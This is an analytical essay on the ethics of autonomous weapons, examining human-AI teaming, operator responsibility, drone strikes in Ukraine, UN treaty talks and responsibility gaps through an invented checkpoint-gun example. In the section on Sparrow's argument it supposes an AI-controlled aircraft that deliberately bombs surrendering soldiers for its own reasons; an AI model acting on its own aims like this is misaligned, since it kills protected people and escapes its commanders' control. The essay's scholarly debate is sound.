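Malone's explanation is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. For example, people who can't recognise a fake review don't know when to overrule a program that can.

Most of those experiments used older classifiers, which resemble the one at the gate. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since examined generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In October 2026 they reported 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on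 far fewer results, because only 171 included a test of the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments. Dividing the work into separate subtasks was associated with better results, although this doesn't show that it caused them.

Some newer studies do find a gain from combining people and AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't merely copying its answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models outperformed groups of only people or only models. People and machines made different errors, which partly cancelled out. That is a good reason to combine their judgements, but combining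 them doesn't require people and machines to behave like a team.

A ministry therefore can't assume that adding an operator makes the system at the gate more accurate. If the classifier is better than the operators at telling a bomb from a bread van, their vetoes may well make the labels less accurate. The experiments don't yet justify removing the operators, because they scored performance on a defined task, and the operator at the gate also has to notice the bus queue, weigh the harm to it and answer for the decision. They support testing the operators, the classifier and the combination separately, and having the operator watch the pavement instead of judging again what is in the van.

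### Humans as handlers

Wood proposes that soldiers should think of themselves as handlers of AI systems, in the way that some soldiers handle combat dogs. Wood compares this analogy with two others. Some writers liken unpredictable weapons to child soldiers, but that comparison brings in all the wrongs of using children in war and suggests more unpredictability than any army should accept. Others describe a fusion of human and machine as a centaur, which is half human and half horse. Wood thinks the centaur analogy has been useful but hides the worrying cases, in which the machine does something the human half didn't intend.

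A dog is trained and usually reliable, but nobody can see into its mind and it may disobey. Handlers manage because they know the dog. Wood concludes that familiarity matters more than transparency, and draws practical consequences for each stage of a system's life:

1. During training, future handlers work alongside the engineers, learn what data the system learns from and actively try to make it fail.
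2. In the field, the handler judges whether conditions are safe enough to "take off the leash", and must halt a strike if they aren't.
3. Afterwards, the handler helps to diagnose faults and has a say in any retraining.

The handler is then responsible for what the system does, as a dog handler is responsible if the dog bites someone. Wood thinks this resolves much of the worry about responsibility gaps, which are cases where nobody seems to be an appropriate target of blame.

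Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs fails in some respects. A confused dog is a single failure, but a fault in networked software can affect every weapon that runs it. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while software fails because of bad data, jamming or sabotage, so handlers have to watch for different signs.

Two further problems are more serious for the gate. Handlers develop good instincts only if they get feedback, and an operator who sees 600 false alarms for every bomb will become familiar with false alarms but get very little experience with bombs. Also, a dog's behavior changes little from one day to the next, but a software update can change how a classifier behaves overnight. Giving handlers a say in retraining helps only if they also get time to learn the new version.

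Wood's view of responsibility depends on the handler having these powers. An operator who took part in training, knows that grey vans confuse the classifier and is allowed to switch the weapon off can fairly be held responsible for leaving it on. But if the operator arrived last week and was given a finished classifier, they are a handler in name only, and blaming them would create the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

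The proposal is therefore strongest as a demand on training. The weakest part is Wood's claim that handlers should see AI systems as collaborators whether or not they are. Wood argues that people are careless with things they regard as mere tools, but soldiers handle explosives with great care without thinking of them as colleagues.

### Attachment and moral injury

Soldiers can also become too attached to their machines. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names and genders. Some mourned a damaged robot as they would a dead comrade, and some asked the workshop to repair its original parts instead of replacing them. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025) takes these reports from research on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human. Wood describes a soldier who ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to recover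 a robot.

These are anecdotes, so they don't show how common such attachment is. But armies buy these robots partly to lose robots instead of soldiers, and a soldier who risks death for one defeats that purpose. Wood suggests pairing handlers with a program that can move from one robot body to another, so that the handlers can abandon the body.

Alexander, a US Navy officer, is more concerned with the moral injury operators may suffer when the machine kills the wrong person. Moral injury is lasting damage to someone's conscience after they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. It centres on guilt and shame, so clinicians distinguish it from post-traumatic stress disorder, which centres on fear.

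Many writers expect autonomous weapons to reduce moral injury. Alexander reports that Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar consider it ethically imperative to send these weapons in place of people, because this would spare soldiers moral injury. Paul Scharre, who wrote a well-known book on autonomous weapons, also presumes that fewer soldiers would suffer, but thinks that someone ought to bear the moral burden of war.

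Alexander replies that operators may become morally "enmeshed" with the machine and feel burdened by acts they didn't choose. Part of the argument comes from the philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool form a new collective agent when they act together. Latour's claim does little to support the conclusion, since people use tools all day without feeling guilty about what the tools do.

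Moral luck provides a better argument. Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of the driver's own. Nobody should blame the driver, but most people would expect the driver to feel terrible, and would think something was wrong with a driver who didn't. An operator whose weapon selected the bread van without the operator's input is in much the same position. A company commander who can't control what each marine does in a firefight may feel something similar.

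Alexander cites one study that found no significant difference in mental-health diagnoses between pilots of remotely flown and manned aircraft, and a review of other studies that found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. So distance alone doesn't seem to protect crews' mental health. But this evidence is indirect. Drone crews choose the target and fire the weapon themselves, so the studies can't show what happens when a machine chooses the target.

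By contrast, Tsamados and colleagues cite research that operators' sense of agency declines and they disengage morally as automation increases. The same operator might feel detached during the shift and start to think about the baker's family ten years later, a possibility Alexander also raises. In either case, how guilty operators feel is a poor guide to how guilty they are. The base should offer them care without treating their remorse as a confession, and an inquiry shouldn't take a lack of remorse as proof that they did nothing wrong.

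### What each model changes

| Model | Interface | Training | Blame for hitting the bread van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Shows a label and how often such labels are wrong | Reading the display and knowing its faults | Lies with the people who built, bought or used it |
| Subordinate | Takes orders, reports back and lets the operator step in | Staying alert and taking over | Lies with the supervisor, if there was time to step in |
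| Teammate | Lets each side tell the other about limits and changes | Repeated exercises with operators and machine together | Blurs easily, unless each person has a stated duty |
| Trained animal | Shows the warning signs a handler has learned, and gives a quick way to hold fire | Handlers help to train, test and repair the system | Lies with the handler who released it, if that handler knew it well and could refuse |

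Designers can combine parts of different rows. At the gate, the classifier could warn operators about rain, as in the team model, and future operators could spend weeks trying to fool it, as handlers would. The classifier should still count as a tool when blame is assigned, because a machine can't bear any. The base should also be consistent in how it treats the classifier. If instructors teach operators to treat it as a trusted teammate, an inquiry can't fairly fault them later for not treating it as a fallible instrument.

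## Choosing which decisions a machine may carry out

When a submarine crew picks out an enemy warship and fires a guided torpedo at it, the crew decides to sink the ship and the torpedo carries out that decision, even though it steers itself for several minutes. Van Diggelen and colleagues base their account of meaningful human control on this difference between making a decision and carrying it out. In their account, people must make every moral decision, but a machine may carry out decisions that people have made beforehand.

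The difference is harder to apply to the acoustic mine and the unmanned vessel that they compare with the torpedo.

| Weapon | What people settle beforehand | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Guided torpedo | This ship, now | The route |
| Acoustic mine | The sound of a certain ship | When the attack happens, and what the ship is doing by then |
| Unmanned vessel | The area, the classifier and its training examples | Which contacts are threats |

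Van Diggelen and colleagues concentrate on how precisely people have described the target, but the time between the decision and the attack matters too. A mine might correctly identify its target ship and sink it a week after the crew surrendered. The mine would have worked exactly as instructed, but nobody decided to kill sailors who had surrendered. A decision made in advance therefore covers a later attack only if the facts it was based on still hold.

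The chapter *Meaningful human command* (2023) takes the idea of deciding in advance furthest. It proposes advance control directives, in which commanders work out before a battle what a weapon should do in various circumstances, so that it can act quickly when nobody has time to intervene. The directives are meant to keep the commander morally and legally responsible, and to reduce moral injury because the weapon acts on the commander's own values. Like the instructions a patient writes for future medical care, they require the writer to foresee the situation. A commander at the gate could order the gun to hold fire if anyone is within 20 metres of the car. The order is clear, but the gun can follow it only if the software can recognise a child behind a parked van.

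Van Diggelen and colleagues also set a much stricter condition, that a machine must do nothing by itself that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would rule out the classifier at the gate, because operators rarely look at a car it hasn't labelled. They almost certainly don't intend this, since they also recommend software that estimates civilian harm for a human decision-maker. A more workable rule would let a machine inform or narrow a decision if someone has knowingly chosen how it does so and someone else can check the result before it becomes irreversible.

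### Two cases from Ukraine

Armed forces have already given machines more autonomy than a torpedo has. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) disclosed a Ukrainian test from two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

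The account comes from the Ukrainian drone industry, which has a commercial interest in such claims. A later article in the same journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and treats it as unconfirmed.

If the account is right, the drones had little to interpret, because an order to destroy everything does not require distinguishing one person from another. The people who gave the order made the moral decision, and it was extremely broad. Even if they knew that only enemy soldiers were in the area, the drones had no evident way to spare someone who was wounded or trying to surrender.

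The 6 July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia that Moffett describes is better documented. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage, and the New York Times published their findings in August. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the report. The drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz identifies as propane tanks at a petrol station. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets (19), Oleksiy Svirin (41) and Roman Karpiy (48). Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that investigators could read the object-recognition code because its developers had not encrypted it.

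Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, since the operators selected a category of target and not a particular victim. But a drone under remote control can also hit a wall, and the clearest wrong was the human decision to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. Autonomy removed the chance for someone to see people running for shelter and divert the drone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes the general point in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of such weapons probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

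### Human dignity

One objection to letting machines make lethal decisions would apply even if the weapon never hit the wrong person. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral red line, and that better technology can't fix this. The usual argument is that killing a person can be justified only if someone recognises them as a human being and judges that there is sufficient reason to kill them. On this view, a machine responds to a pattern in its sensor data without recognising anyone as a human being, so it treats the person it kills as an object, even if they were a lawful target.

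Artillery is an obvious problem for this argument, because a gunner who fires at a position 20 kilometres away doesn't consider the individual soldiers there either. A defender can answer that the gunner at least judges that the position is worth attacking now, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon for ten minutes over a small area makes a similar judgement. The argument therefore counts much more clearly against long, loosely defined missions than against autonomy itself.

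The philosopher Leonard Kahn raises further problems in a collection edited by Lucas, Syse and colleagues (2023), *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*. Dignity is a contested concept, and those who want a ban haven't agreed on any property that all autonomous weapons share and that always violates it. Kahn also finds an absolute ban implausible when limited use might serve a good cause. Kahn's alternative, "restrictionism", sets a minimum standard of respect. An action in a just war meets it if and only if:

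1. the action is militarily necessary;
2. it distinguishes between combatants and non-combatants;
3. it doesn't target non-combatants;
4. it minimises all incidental harm to them.

A weapon would meet the standard by acting as a responsible combatant would. Kahn leaves open whether any weapon can.

This standard is useful to engineers because they can test behaviour, but it doesn't answer the objection that no person made the judgement, even if the machine behaves as if one had. The fourth condition also doesn't ensure that an attack is proportionate, because an attack that causes the least harm possible for its purpose can still cause too much.

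But the driver of the bread van would probably prefer whichever arrangement is less likely to kill them. If a machine made far fewer fatal mistakes than a human operator, it would be strange to insist on the operator out of respect for the driver. Dignity seems a good reason not to build weapons that target people by category, but it doesn't seem to justify accepting many more civilian deaths.

### Distinction, proportionality and judgement

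Another objection is that machines can't apply the two duties towards civilians, distinction and proportionality. In written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark argues that sensing an object the size and shape of a rifle is different from judging who is carrying it and why. Software uses physical features as proxies for moral ones. Proportionality is harder still, because there is no common unit for comparing a human life with a military objective, so software can't calculate whether an attack is proportionate.

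Ramos (2026) makes a similar case from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In 2009 Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour battle in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team indicated that the enemy was approaching, so Ramos authorised fire, which hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos still wants people to make such decisions, because a child crouching at a roadside may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and telling these apart requires understanding intent and context. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to misidentify.

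The story supports this conclusion less well than Ramos thinks. A trained officer with excellent information made the wrong decision, and Ramos admits that software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped. The claim that software only matches shapes is also becoming outdated, since current AI models can describe a whole street scene and discuss what the people in it may be doing. Testing at each site, rather than philosophical argument, has to establish whether they can do this reliably, within seconds and against an enemy who is trying to fool them.

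Human judgement has an advantage at the gate if the operator can notice something missing from the training examples, such as a van with its hazard lights on because a passenger is in labour. But an operator with 3 seconds and a narrow camera view relies on much the same crude signs as the classifier. The argument from judgement therefore justifies human approval only when the operator has enough time and a good enough view to use their judgement.

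Enemark adds that acting well sometimes means not doing what the rules allow. Soldiers have spared enemies they could lawfully have killed, and have disobeyed bad orders. A machine that has only rules will fire on a car bomb as soon as they permit it, but a human operator might see that the driver is a terrified teenager whom the attackers forced to drive, and wait a second longer for the barrier to stop the car.

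An engineer can avoid programming a machine to weigh lives against the defence of the base by using a limit that errs on the side of restraint. The order to hold fire if anyone is within 20 metres prevents many disproportionate attacks, but also some proportionate ones. The people who chose that distance made the moral decision, and they accepted that a bomb may get through because a pedestrian was near it.

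In *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini turn these arguments into three roles that a person must keep. They derive a "fail-safe actor" from concerns about the law of war, an "accountability attractor" from concerns about responsibility, and a "moral agency enactor" from concerns about dignity. The second role is dangerous on its own, because a person who is accountable for the weapon but cannot stop it is in a moral crumple zone.

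### Fewer errors, and no fear or revenge

Supporters of delegation point out that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge, as well as by mistake. A machine doesn't act from these motives, and it doesn't need to shoot early to save itself. Enemark acknowledges that if machines also made fewer mistakes, states would seem to have a duty to pursue that improvement for the sake of future victims.

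Whether the machine would make fewer mistakes depends on where it is used. The invented numbers for the gate show how difficult it can be to avoid attacking innocent cars. With a thousand cars a day and one bomb a month, about one car in 30,000 carries a bomb. If the gun fired at every car that the classifier labels on its strict setting, it would attack about 150 cars a month, and on average 0.8 of them would contain a bomb. For even half of the attacked cars to contain bombs, the classifier would have to raise only one false alarm for every 37,500 innocent cars, instead of one for every 200.

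Adding an operator to confirm the labels doesn't remove the problem. Even if the operator recognised every labelled bomb, most of the cars attacked would be innocent if the operator also attacked more than about one in 190 of the innocent cars labelled as bombs. These odds are a reason never to fire on a label alone, even if an operator confirms it. The guards need further evidence, such as the car driving at a closed barrier.

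The gun's lack of emotion also helps less than it seems to, because the commander who sets its threshold may be angry. A guard told to fire on every van after a bombing might refuse, but software will apply the new setting. A bad setting also affects every car until someone notices, whereas a frightened guard makes one bad decision at a time.

Enemark is also concerned that supporters usually compare machines with the worst human conduct, and rarely with what better training could achieve. If human conduct got worse, this reasoning would allow machines to get worse as well.

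### Risk to soldiers and the threshold for war

Sending a machine can protect the person who would otherwise have gone. Van Diggelen and colleagues ask whether it would be moral to expose soldiers to direct fire because a robot didn't meet the requirement for human control in every conceivable situation. At the base, the alternative to a remote gun may be a guard who walks up to the cars. Protecting people is a strong argument for remote operation, but not by itself for autonomy, because the operators are safe indoors whether they or the machine selects the target.

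Critics answer that governments will go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers. Enemark warns that machines could also speed up attack and defence so much that a conflict escalates before anyone understands it. Either effect could outweigh the benefit of better conduct in each attack. For example, if autonomous weapons halved the average civilian deaths per attack but tripled the number of attacks, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

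Nobody knows the real figures, and the argument that such weapons make governments more willing to go to war also counts against body armour and cruise missiles. That argument matters most to the government that decides how many of the weapons to buy and where to send them. The designers of one gate can do little about it, although a commander may well be tempted to use a gun more often if the base can use it without loss to itself.

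### The ethical governor and artificial moral agents

If machines are going to use force, perhaps engineers should build ethics into them. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed this in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Arkin named the central component an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and in simplified form works like this:

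1. The robot's control software proposes a lethal action.
2. The governor compares the action with prohibitions taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If it breaks one, the governor blocks it.
3. The governor checks whether the robot's orders require this attack. If they don't, the robot may not fire.
4. The governor estimates the damage to civilians and civilian property, and looks for a weapon and a way of using it that keep the damage within limits. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

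The default is therefore not to fire. Arkin claims only that such a robot could eventually behave better than human soldiers, not that it would be perfect.

The governor is only as reliable as the information it receives. If the classifier mistakes a delivery van for a car bomb and fails to detect the bus queue, the gun may fire even though the governor has followed every rule. Step 4 also needs a number for acceptable harm, so whoever enters it judges proportionality in advance, without seeing the street. Enemark adds that in a real dilemma, both following a rule and breaking it can turn out badly, and that adding more rules won't solve this.

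An artificial moral agent is a machine that uses a computational model of morality to make moral decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues report that the idea is controversial and the technology immature. They suggest that such a machine's moral reasoning may be only a shallow simulation, because it doesn't experience grief, fear or regret. They also present the opposing argument that if all the values in the model came from people, its decisions would be indirectly under human control, and that this may be the only feasible form of control for very capable machines in complicated settings. That account of control seems too generous, since parents also give their children values without controlling what they do thirty years later.

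Engineers can let the governor block an attack but never start one, which gives much of the benefit without settling whether a machine can be a moral agent. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest something similar, a machine that only recognises when a situation is morally sensitive and leaves the decision to a person. At the gate, software could lock the gun whenever it detects someone near the target. An error would keep the gun from firing. That is still dangerous because attackers could learn to drive car bombs past the bus queue, so the base would need another way to stop a car.

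### The moral operational design domain

So far, whether a machine may fire has depended heavily on where it is. Van Diggelen and colleagues capture this with the concept of a moral operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system, as designed, will operate in a morally acceptable way. Designers must describe these conditions, and users must keep the system within them.

Their example is Goalkeeper, a naval gun that the defence company Thales makes to protect ships against missiles. It can fire autonomously, but navies use this mode only in a well-defined context. Comparing Goalkeeper with the base shows which features make this use acceptable.

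| Condition | Goalkeeper in automatic mode | A gun that selects cars at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An incoming missile with nobody aboard | A car with at least one person in it |
| Identification | High speed makes the target easy to recognise | A car bomb looks like any other car |
| Surroundings | Open water, where falling debris does less harm | A street with buildings, staff and bystanders |
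| Consequence of a mistaken shot | Usually wasted ammunition | Usually a dead civilian |

The same gun would fall outside its domain in a busy harbour, even with unchanged hardware. A defensive role does not guarantee safety either, as the Patriot's attacks on friendly forces show.

Some systems have an empty domain, which amounts to a ban. Van Diggelen and colleagues think this applies to systems that can do great harm and are too unpredictable for people to control.

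A domain protects people only if someone can tell when the system is leaving it. Enemark's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then crashes into the radar. Designers have limited where and how long it flies. But operators apparently can't always call it off if people come close to the radar, so an attack may begin inside the domain and end outside it. By contrast, a missile attack on a ship is over in seconds, which leaves little time for conditions to change.

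Enemark also warns about human control that is easy to hand over. An operator under pressure will be tempted to let the machine select targets if it takes only the flick of a switch. If a function must stay human, it is safer to build a weapon that can't perform it. A navy would give up a good deal by doing this, since Goalkeeper needs its automatic mode, but the base would give up much less.

Two popular ways of deciding which weapons to allow can also conflict, as they do for the Harpy. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would ban weapons with people out of the loop but allow some with people on the loop under restrictive conditions. The Harpy fails this test when nobody can intervene. A test based on the target would be more favorable to it, because a military radar is never a civilian object. Designers who define a domain have to consider both whether a person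 can intervene and what the weapon targets.

### What governments have agreed

The ICRC has asked governments to use international law to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon wouldn't pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire them.

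The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack objects only if they are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become military objectives through their use, and can lose that status when their use changes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. An autonomous weapon might strike the bus after the troops have stopped using it.

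Governments discussed such rules in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so each has a veto. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The legal news site Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five years of talks about them. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

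Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened over the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

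The UN talks produced a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, which may or may not be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the outcome and on 3 December again called for a ban on weapons that target people, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

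Russia is right that distinction and proportionality already bind anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. But these duties don't specify how predictable the weapon must be or what a person must know before activating it, and a design team needs to know both. Until governments agree on the answers, a ministry has to set its own. It could voluntarily adopt the ICRC's limits, which would also reduce the risk of having to rebuild the weapon if those limits become law.

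### Limits set by suppliers

Some AI companies restrict what armed forces may do with their products, but such limits have proved fragile. In February 2025 Google voluntarily removed from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons. A year later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

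Limits also fail when products reach people the supplier never dealt with. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia used a small Nvidia computer that isn't sold in Russia but is available from resellers, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. In September 2026 the Guardian reported, citing Anthropic, that Russian developers had used AI to build software for attack drones.

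A supplier's refusal can matter when an army wants the most capable models, which only a few companies make. A refusal would hardly affect the base, since a ministry can train a car classifier on ordinary hardware with its own engineers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies to be liable for the weapons they build, and complains that the experts' draft text for Geneva assigned them no responsibility.

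### Dividing the decisions at the gate

The gate's designers can now ask, for each step of an attack, what harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Step | Who takes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Label a car | The classifier, at a threshold the commander has chosen | A person can still ignore the label |
| Close the steel barrier | The classifier may do this alone | An innocent driver loses about a minute |
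| Select a car for attack | An operator | The error can kill, and nobody can reverse it |
| Track the car and time the shot | The gun, after an operator has selected that car | This carries out the operator's decision |
| Hold fire if someone is close | The software may do this alone, by a rule the commander has set | The error favours restraint, and the barrier is still there |

Letting the machine close the barrier makes it easier to choose a threshold. The base can use the sensitive setting, which produces 20 labels a day, to close the barrier, and the strict setting, which produces 5, to show an operator a possible target. The barrier then closes 20 times a day and would stop 95 of every 100 car bombs if it always closed in time, but 15 of the 20 drivers never appear on an operator's screen as someone to shoot. The barrier has to stand well away from the bus stop, because an attacker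 may set off the bomb on reaching it.

The gun's domain could then be narrow. An operator must be able to see the car and the pavement, the barrier must be working, and the car must have driven at the barrier after it closed. If fog hides the pavement or the video link fails, the gun locks and the guards rely on the barrier and the concrete blocks.

A commander may also ask for an automatic mode, in case three cars attack at once and the operators can't keep up. In daytime traffic, there is no situation in which the mode should be allowed to fire. Firing on the system's labels would produce too many false alarms, and a car that hits the barrier may have a driver who is ill or whose brakes have failed. The best case for the mode is a night curfew, with the road closed and lit and warning signs in place, so that almost any car that breaks through is hostile. Even then, an ambulance may come.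 The mode would also be unlawful under the ICRC's proposal, which would limit such weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, because a car full of explosives is a military objective only by its use.

The designers should therefore leave out the automatic mode and tell the commander that, without it, one car may reach the gate if three come at once.

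## Settling who is responsible before the system is used

Blame depends largely on what people knew and what they could have changed. Once the designers have warned the commander that a car may get through, the commander can't claim afterwards that nobody foresaw it. People settle much of this before the base switches the gun on, when they decide who sees the test results, who may change the classifier's threshold and who can turn the gun off. If nobody thinks about these decisions until there is an inquiry, the only person who knew about a fault may have had no power to do anything about it.

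### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers accept two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known what they were doing or been at fault for not knowing. An operator lacks control if they fire because a colleague knocks their arm, and lacks knowledge if they fire on a bread van that they have every reason to think is full of explosives. But ignorance does not excuse an operator who could easily have looked and didn't.

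Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can leave nobody who meets these conditions. With an ordinary product, the instructions divide responsibility between maker and user. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect that when they light one. Matthias thinks this division breaks down for learning machines, roughly as follows:

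1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for something they couldn't sufficiently control.
2. To control a machine, a person must be able to predict what it will do.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given case.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast, has information that people lack, or would cost too much to watch.
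5. So there is a growing class of machine actions for which it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.

One example is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have foreseen this, because the lift had altered its own settings since installation. A lift that learns by trial and error is also bound to make some mistakes.

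Matthias accepts that some harms are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. A responsibility gap is more troubling because people feel that someone ought to take the blame.

The argument is weakest on what a person has to predict to be responsible. The manufacturer can know that some lifts will strand people, even though it can't know that this lift will strand this executive. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it doesn't rule out errors, even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly. But people can be responsible without being certain of the outcome. A driver who races through a village doesn't know whether a child will run out, but is still to blame for hitting one.

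Matthias also assumes that society can't do without learning machines. That may be true of the lifts in a 90-floor tower, but a military base that doesn't trust its automated gun can use a barrier instead.

If the classifier at the gate changes only when engineers retrain it, it fits the argument less well than the lift does, because the engineers can test the same version that the operators will use. They still can't tell from its internal numbers why it labelled one grey van and not another, but human decisions are hard to inspect too. DKI APCSS makes this point about soldiers, whose decisions have always depended on imperfect information, memory, fear and lack of time, but courts have still convicted soldiers of war crimes.

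### Programmer, commander or machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses the gap to argue against autonomous weapons altogether. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and has not mistaken the soldiers for fighters. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should stand trial when an AI does it.

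The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the buyer that the aircraft can attack the wrong targets, the buyer took on the risk. A truly autonomous machine can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison is fair if the weapon is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them, so in his view blaming the commander for the result would be unfair.

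Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer and if people who discovered it was innocent would feel they had wronged it. Sparrow expects no such machine in the foreseeable future. If one did exist, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare soldiers' lives, because it would be a soldier whose life mattered.

Sparrow adds the premise that an army fights justly only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the people it kills. Killing enemies without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. If none of the programmers, the commander or the machine can justly be held responsible, using the weapon is wrong. Sparrow thinks that blaming the commander anyway would only move the injustice from the victims to the commander.

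This argument concerns a machine far more independent than anything at the gate. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons are still comparable to artillery. A classifier that confuses a bread van with a car bomb has no aims that compete with those of its designers. It works badly, and the people who supply or use it can be at fault for that.

One part of the argument does apply to the gate. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to shoot, but relies on a computer to identify the aircraft. An operator with a few seconds to act on the label "threat" is in the same position. Requiring human approval therefore establishes who selected the car, but not who is responsible for the label.

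### Knowingly taking a risk

In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) replies that unpredictability doesn't excuse people who know about it. If politicians and commanders deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that it may cause great harm in unpredictable ways, they are morally responsible for unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller states that there is no moral gap, even if there is a legal one.

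The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander who sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets controls whether it puts anyone there at risk, even though the commander doesn't control whether it hits a particular truck. The drone stays on the ground unless the commander orders it to fly. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. Nobody would excuse the killer for being unable to control which captive dies.

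The comparison is persuasive about control but less so about blame, because the killer has no good reason to start the machine and a commander may have one. Himmelreich addresses this with another example, in which the leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the risk, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader must answer for the decision, and perhaps apologise, even if it was right. Blame is appropriate only if the leader was negligent or reckless.

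This seems a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible for what today's weapons do, but only if the commander had a real choice and decent information. A commander who was ordered to use the gun, and who could learn about it only from the manufacturer's brochure, has not knowingly accepted much responsibility.

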